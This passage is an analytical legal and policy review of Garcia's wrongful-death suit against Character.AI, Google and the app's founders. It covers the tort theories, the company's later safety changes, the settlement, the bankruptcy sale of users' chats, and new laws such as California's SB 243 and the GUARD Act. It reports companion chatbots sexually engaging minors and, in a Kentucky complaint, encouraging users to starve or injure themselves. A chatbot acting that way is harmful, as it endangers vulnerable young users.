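This is a broad principle to apply to a product made of words. Bambauer points out in *Negligent AI Speech*, an earlier article on duty, that people have always given bad advice and wrong information on a very large scale. If foreseeable harm were enough to create a duty, a great deal of ordinary talk would lead to lawsuits. Garcia's best reply is that Character.AI, unlike someone who gives bad advice once, ran the system throughout Setzer's ten months of use and could have changed it at any time.

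She also had to prove a defect. The main test in Florida is whether a product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The App Store rating would have helped her, since few parents expect sexual role-play from an app rated 12+. The company could have pointed to the replies that Setzer had apparently edited, and to the characters' replies discouraging him from suicide.

Causation was probably the hardest part. Defendants in suicide cases commonly argue that the death was the person's own act and breaks the causal chain between their conduct and the harm. The usual answer is that suicide does not break the chain if it was one of the risks that made the conduct wrongful. That answer fits Garcia's theory well, but it does not show that Setzer would have lived if the app had been safer.

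In a September 2025 brief attached to Garcia's Senate testimony, her lawyers told the court that their most significant evidence on this point was one of the unpublished messages from Setzer's last minutes. They argued that a jury should decide causation, and the deadline for gathering evidence was still eight months away.

The failure-to-warn claims also had a causation problem, because under Florida law a plaintiff who never read a product's warning cannot claim that a missing warning caused the harm. The defendants objected that Garcia had not alleged any habit of reading warnings or monitoring her son's technology. Conway knew of no authority requiring her to allege this, and found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept him off the app if warned. But Goldman asked whether Garcia, who was not the app's user, would ever have seen a warning inside it. A warning in the app store or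 sent directly to parents would have been more useful to her case.

### What Character.AI changed

Character.AI announced its first changes on 22 October 2024, the day Garcia filed her suit, and kept adding to them for a year. Most correspond to complaints from her or the other families.

| Alleged defect | The company's later change | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Weak response to talk of suicide | Better detection of harmful messages, alongside a hotline pop-up | October 2024 |
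| Long sessions and confusion about what is real | A notice after an hour and a clearer disclaimer in each chat | October 2024 |
| Sexual content in minors' chats | A separate, more restricted model for teenagers, who also lost the ability to edit replies | December 2024 |
| Nothing to alert parents | A weekly email with time spent and most-used characters | March 2025 |
| No real age check | The company's own age-estimation model, combined with outside tools | October 2025 |
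| Open-ended companion chat for minors | An end to such chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025, with a two-hour daily limit in the meantime | October 2025 |

The weekly email might have shown Garcia that her son was spending hours with one character, which she says she did not know. The email did not include the messages, and a teenager had to turn it on by entering a parent's address. The separate model also relied at first on the age a user typed in, so a child could avoid it by claiming to be an adult. The age checks came almost a year later.

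The early measures do not seem to have worked well. After Garcia sued, reporters at Futurism, a technology news site, looked through the app and found characters built around suicidal ideation, self-harm and school shootings. The company removed the ones they flagged, but in early 2025 the reporters said more were still "trivially easy" to find. In September 2025 Garcia told the Senate about a report by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action on sexual exploitation and manipulation in children's accounts. The group's adult testers, posing as children, had logged 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation.

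Both tests measured what a determined tester could get from the app, not how often ordinary teenagers encountered such content or came to harm. But both took place after the company had promised safer chats for minors. The company's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s suggests it no longer thought filters were enough, though by then it was also facing lawsuits and questions from regulators.

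Garcia could not simply have shown a jury this table. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally cannot use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a design defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, companies would have a reason to leave dangerous products as they are. The rule has exceptions. For example, if Character.AI had disputed that a separate model for teenagers was feasible, the judge could have let Garcia show that the company built one ten months after Setzer died.

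### Why Garcia sued Google

The founders of Character.AI had developed chatbots at Google. De Freitas led the team behind LaMDA, an LLM for open-ended conversation, and Shazeer had helped invent techniques that most modern LLMs use. They wanted to release their chatbot to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left Google in November 2021 and opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022.

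In May 2023 Character.AI agreed to buy computing power from Google Cloud, and Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed Character.AI's model and rehired the founders and several key employees. Garcia alleged that the startup had let Google get around its own safety rules, keep its brand out of the experiment, and take back the technology later.

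This history alone doesn't make Google liable. The 2024 deal came five months after Setzer died, so it cannot have caused his death. Garcia had to tie Google to the app Setzer used, and she had three legal theories for doing so.

One of Garcia's theories was that Google was liable because it had made a component of the app. The maker of a part is liable if the part is defective and causes harm, or if the maker substantially takes part in building it into a product that becomes defective as a result. Conway said that Google would not be liable merely because Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. Conway accepted this for the time being, and identified the human-like nature of the LLM as the alleged defect.

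Goldman feared that this would make any company that supplies an LLM strictly liable for whatever other developers build with it, and that suppliers would stop sharing their models. Conway's distinction between published technology and active involvement limits this risk but does not remove it, because a supplier whose model is itself defective is liable even if it took no part in designing the final app.

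Garcia's second theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. For knowledge, Conway pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA. For help, she pointed to the cloud services, which Garcia said Google had tailored to Character.AI's needs. The alleged tailoring distinguished the case from *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist group's use of services open to everyone.

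The inference about knowledge is weak, because a company could know in 2021 that one chatbot was risky without knowing in 2023 that another company's app was defective. Goldman added that Google might have believed that it or Character.AI had since dealt with the problem.

The third theory was unjust enrichment, which in Florida requires a benefit that passes directly from the plaintiff to the defendant. Conway therefore rejected the argument that Google had profited by licensing a model trained on users' chats. She let the claim continue only because Garcia also alleged that Google had access to Setzer's own data, and she noted that discovery might disprove this.

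Google said that it strongly disagreed with the decision and that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. It also told Futurism that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

Shazeer supported part of this denial in a sworn statement in August 2025. He said Character.AI's model drew on research he had published while at Google but contained no Google trade secrets, proprietary code or proprietary data. Until March 2023 the company had bought most of its computing power from Microsoft and Oracle, and it chose Google Cloud after considering another provider. Shazeer was a defendant and worked for Google again, so his statement alone would not have settled the matter. But if he was right, the component theory would have been weak, because the app had run for months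 without Google's chips and Google's liability would have rested mainly on selling computing power to a customer.

### The founders' challenge to the court's power

The founders live in California, and Garcia conceded that they lacked the ties to Florida that would normally let a court there hear a case against them. She argued instead that Character.AI was their "alter ego", a company they controlled so completely that its dealings in Florida counted as theirs. That argument requires proof that they dominated the company and used it for an improper purpose, and that the misuse caused the harm. Conway let them renew their objection after 90 days of evidence-gathering, and both did, according to Mealey's *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025).

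In his motion, Shazeer described Character Technologies as an ordinary startup with a board, outside accountants and about $190 million from investors. He said he had become a minority shareholder when a funding round closed in about March 2023, just before Setzer started using the app. He also argued that the alter-ego rule applies only to companies based in Florida, and that leaving Google to build something Google would not release is not fraud, even if the product turns out to be unsafe.

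Setzer's father had joined the suit by then, and the parents answered in September. They described Shazeer as the chief executive, sole director and majority shareholder, which may have been true only before the funding round. They cited a 2021 appeals court decision that had applied the alter-ego rule to a company from outside the state. They also argued, more simply, that a court has jurisdiction over an executive who personally directs wrongful conduct into its state, whoever owns the company. As evidence of Shazeer's attitude, they quoted him saying on a podcast, "let's just build this thing and launch as fast as we can."

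The parents had better evidence of Shazeer's haste than that the company was a sham. His haste might amount to carelessness, but Florida courts have held that even recklessness does not justify ignoring a company's separate existence. The argument about his personal role was therefore more promising.

In December, Garcia argued again that a co-founder should stay in the case because he essentially controlled the company (Capriel, 2025, *Character.AI Exec Can't Exit Teen's Suicide Suit, Mom Argues*). Law360's running list of its coverage, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, shows no decision on the renewed motions before the settlement a month later. A win for the founders would have rested on where they were sued, not on their conduct, and Garcia could have tried to sue them in California.

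## The settlement, the bankruptcy and the new laws

The founders' challenge was still open on 7 January 2026, when the parties told the court that they had reached a settlement in principle through mediation. The deal covered Character Technologies, Google and both founders. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas.

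### From the January notice to the October dismissal

The Florida court provisionally dismissed Garcia's case straight away. The parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or, with good cause, reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

The settlement terms are confidential, so the public does not know how much the families received or how Google and Character.AI divided the cost. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the court filings, and no court ruled on liability.

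In a joint statement nearly a week after the notice, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center said the company had taken "innovative and decisive steps" on AI safety and teenagers. The law firm had earlier asked a Texas court to take the app offline. The company had since stopped open-ended chat for under-18s, which may explain part of the change in tone. But the two sides wrote the statement together while finishing a settlement, so it is weak evidence that the app had become safe.

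The plaintiffs' lawyers then disagreed over fees. In February, Law360 reported that an Orlando firm had asked the court for a share of the settlement and complained that it had not been kept informed about the deal. A former attorney called the firm's claims "baseless", and a judge ordered the firm to produce documents to support them.

Courts generally have to approve children's settlements because children cannot legally agree to settle. Moen (2026) traced the last steps of this settlement in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a page on an app maker's website that cites the court dockets. The New York plaintiff's notice of dismissal described a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants", which suggests that the settlement covered more families than the five that had sued. A California probate court approved the global settlement in July 2026, and a referee approved each individual settlement on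 11 October.

Setzer's parents dismissed their case with prejudice on 15 October. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) also dates the dismissal to October. The Texas suit ended on 21 October. Moen counted four of the five suits as dismissed by 25 October, apparently leaving out the second Colorado case.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, a day after the referee's approvals and three days before Setzer's parents gave up their claims. People owed money by a bankrupt company normally have to wait alongside its other creditors. The parents' decision to drop their claims therefore suggests that the money had already arrived or would come from a safer source, such as Google or an insurer, but nobody has confirmed this publicly.

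### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which in the US lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

The company's accounts suggest that the cost of running the chatbots was the main problem, although that wording puts the legal trouble first. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from Adams's declaration to the court. Computing cost the company $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Subscription revenue peaked at $2.8 million a month, and revenue from all sources at $5.3 million. Even in its best month,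 the company's revenue covered only about half of its average monthly computing bill for 2025, and it also had to pay employees and lawyers.

Adams said the company tried to close the gap by moving to cheaper chips, adapting openly available models instead of developing its own, and cutting staff. It also introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Computing still cost $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, and salaries and benefits cost another $19.7 million. By August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

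Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported that the company said its legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them. The lawsuits may also have hurt the company indirectly, since the app probably lost some of its heaviest users when it restricted minors. But even at its revenue peak, Character.AI was far from covering its costs, so it would be wrong to say that Garcia's suit bankrupted it.

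### The sale of the app and its users' chats

Disney offered $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of the company's intellectual property. This made it the "stalking horse" for part of the assets in the bankruptcy sale, the bidder whose offer sets the minimum for an auction. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters without permission.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC opened the bidding for the app itself at $10 million in cash plus some liabilities. The company was incorporated in Delaware on 13 November, a day before Character.AI selected it (Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Character.AI wanted to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, but Judge Brendan Shannon approved the bidder only on condition that the backer be named. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York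 investment firm (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers who can enforce each state's consumer protection laws, had been trying to influence the sale since October. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, reported that 39 states and the District of Columbia gave notice on 14 October of nine conditions that any buyer would have to meet. The conditions included effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers, and a ban on training models on users' chats in ways they had not consented to.

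The states then objected to the auction rules, but Shannon overruled them. They did get a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on how a sale would affect users' data.

By 20 November the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia. It objected that the app's sale would include chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had assigned to flagged users. The company had told users it would not sell their personal information, and the proposed agreement did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections.

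Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. The company valued the winning bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won the licence for its original $20 million. Shannon still has to approve both deals at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

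Character.AI denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said user information was moving with the platform so that people could keep their characters and chats, and that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to Smirks and Pangs.

Excluding minors' accounts only partly addresses the states' most urgent complaint. For years the app relied on the age a user typed in, so some children's accounts probably look like adults'. The states also objected to selling chats that people wrote as minors, and a user who was 16 in 2023 is an adult now.

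The models are a harder problem because, as Jones points out, deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model has already learned from them. Jones also notes that nobody has established whether Setzer's chats helped to train the models now for sale. The states want the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data. They cite orders in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, made the diet company WW International and the photo app Everalbum destroy models built on improperly obtained data. Garcia asked for a similar remedy, "algorithmic disgorgement", in 2024. But both companies had agreed to those orders. A bankruptcy judge also has to get as much as he can for creditors, and a sale without the models would probably bring in much less.

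### The suits by Kentucky and Pennsylvania

The families could settle only their own claims. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies and its founders in state court on 8 January 2026, the day after the settlement notice. He alleges that the company failed to get verifiable consent from the parents of children under 13, used what minors told its chatbots to improve its model, and concealed this.

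In October 2026 his office released parts of the complaint that it had blacked out. In them, the office alleges that some of the app's chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves in 2025, and that a user emailed the company's help centre about an abusive chatbot in March of that year. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, noted that the circumstances of these chats were unclear and that the complaint did not give the users' ages, though it said some were children. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026.

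If the dates are right, these chats took place after the company's first safety changes, which would make them more damaging than similar chats from 2023. One reporter's test more than a year later is weak evidence of how the app behaved in 2025.

Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine, which licenses doctors, brought the state's case by petitioning a state court on 1 May 2026. The attorneys general attached the board's petition to their October notice, which also raised concerns about characters posing as medical professionals.

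Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits against a company, but a state can usually carry on with a suit that enforces its consumer or safety laws. Collecting money is harder, because the state has to claim from the same limited pool as other creditors. Character.AI is also asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims. An order against the founders, or one that binds the app's new owner, might therefore be more useful to Kentucky than a judgment against what remains of the company.

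States have also sued other chatbot makers. Moen lists a consumer protection suit that Florida brought against OpenAI in June 2026, and suits by at least six more states from 14 October. No court had ruled on any of them by late October.

### The Senate hearing and the FTC inquiry

Lawmakers and regulators had become involved while Garcia's case was pending. On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test, monitor and make money from companion chatbots, and how they limit the harm to children. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such a study normally leads to a report, but the FTC can also use what it learns in later cases.

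Five days later Garcia testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Matthew Raine, who had sued OpenAI after his 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide, also testified. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible. Garcia told the senators that chatbots' memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". The dispute over Character.AI's user data a year later raised much the same concern.

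### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots and most video game characters.

Anyone who offers such a chatbot in California has to:

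- tell users clearly that it is an AI, if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human
- maintain and publish a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours in a continuing chat, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
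- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from sending those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct
- report each year, from July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its crisis referrals and protocols.

A person injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and damages equal to the actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

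SB 243 removes two obstacles that Garcia faced. A California parent suing under it does not have to show that the app is a product or that its maker owed the child a duty of care, because the statute itself creates the duties. The parent still has to show that the violation caused the injury.

The duties towards minors are also fairly weak. They apply only when the company knows a user is a minor, and the law does not require it to check. A reminder every three hours would have done little for Setzer, who, his mother says, already knew he was texting an AI. The suicide protocol could help more if companies design it to catch euphemisms as well as obvious keywords.

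### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act would go much further. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in the Senate with several colleagues on 28 October 2025. The bill would ban companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18. It would also require them to verify every chatbot user's age by a reliable method, such as a government ID, instead of accepting a typed-in birth date. At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that, chatbots would have to disclose that they are not human.

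The bill would also make it a crime, with fines of up to $100,000 per offence, to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it solicits minors for sexual conduct or encourages suicide. The US attorney general and the states would enforce the law, so families would not gain a new right to sue.

The bill would need to pass both houses and get the president's signature. If that does not happen before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

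### Lawsuits or legislation

Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* credits the suit with starting a reckoning in courts and legislatures. The group represented Garcia, so it has an interest in making that claim, but the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) partly supports it. According to that office, several states began investigating Character.AI after a 2024 wrongful death suit whose allegations match Garcia's.

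Private suits can force a company to hand over documents that a legislature might never see, and they are the only one of these routes that pays the families. Garcia's suit revealed Google's internal worries about chatbots and produced a sworn account from Shazeer. But a settlement can end such disclosure at any point, and the public has still not seen the messages from Setzer's last minutes. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expected a long period of further litigation. Garcia can hardly be blamed for settling, since she had no obligation to spend years in court to set a precedent for other people.

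Statutes set rules before anyone is hurt, and they apply to companies that nobody has sued. They also last longer than a company's promises. The Illinois attorney general's office warned that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors went beyond what SB 243 required, and the lawsuits may have prompted it. But the company announced the decision on 29 October 2025, sixteen days after Newsom signed SB 243 and one day after the senators introduced the GUARD Act, which makes it very hard to say which pressure mattered most.

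Critics of age checks object mainly on privacy grounds. To keep children out, a company has to check adults too, and many people would rather not link their identity to intimate conversations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes the GUARD Act for this reason. The bill's sponsors can answer that it limits the age data companies may collect and forbids them to sell it. Character.AI's bankruptcy makes that answer less reassuring, because the states have had to fight the sale of users' personal data in court, with only weeks to spare, even though they argue that existing law already bars it. Estimating age from a user's behaviour avoids collecting IDs, but it makes mistakes and requires the company to analyse the chats.

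The speech objection is strongest against a complete ban. In *Brown*, the video game case that Character.AI relied on, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors, who have First Amendment rights. Supporters of a ban can argue that a companion chatbot is not like a game, or that its output is not speech, but no court has settled that question. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding age checks for pornography sites helps them only with sexual content. SB 243 is easier to defend because it mostly requires disclosures and safety procedures and leaves minors free to use the chatbots.

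Newsom made a similar distinction when he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243, because he feared that it could amount to a total ban on minors' use of these products. His critics could point out that companies had already had years to make companion chat safe for teenagers, and that Character.AI gave up after a year of trying.

A ban could also hurt some of the children it is meant to protect. When Character.AI announced its ban, lawyers for the families told Fortune they worried about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young users who had become dependent on the chatbots. The New York suit alleged that a girl attempted suicide after her mother took the app away. This risk is a good reason to phase a ban in and offer support, as Character.AI partly did with its daily time limits, but a weaker reason to let new children form the same attachment.
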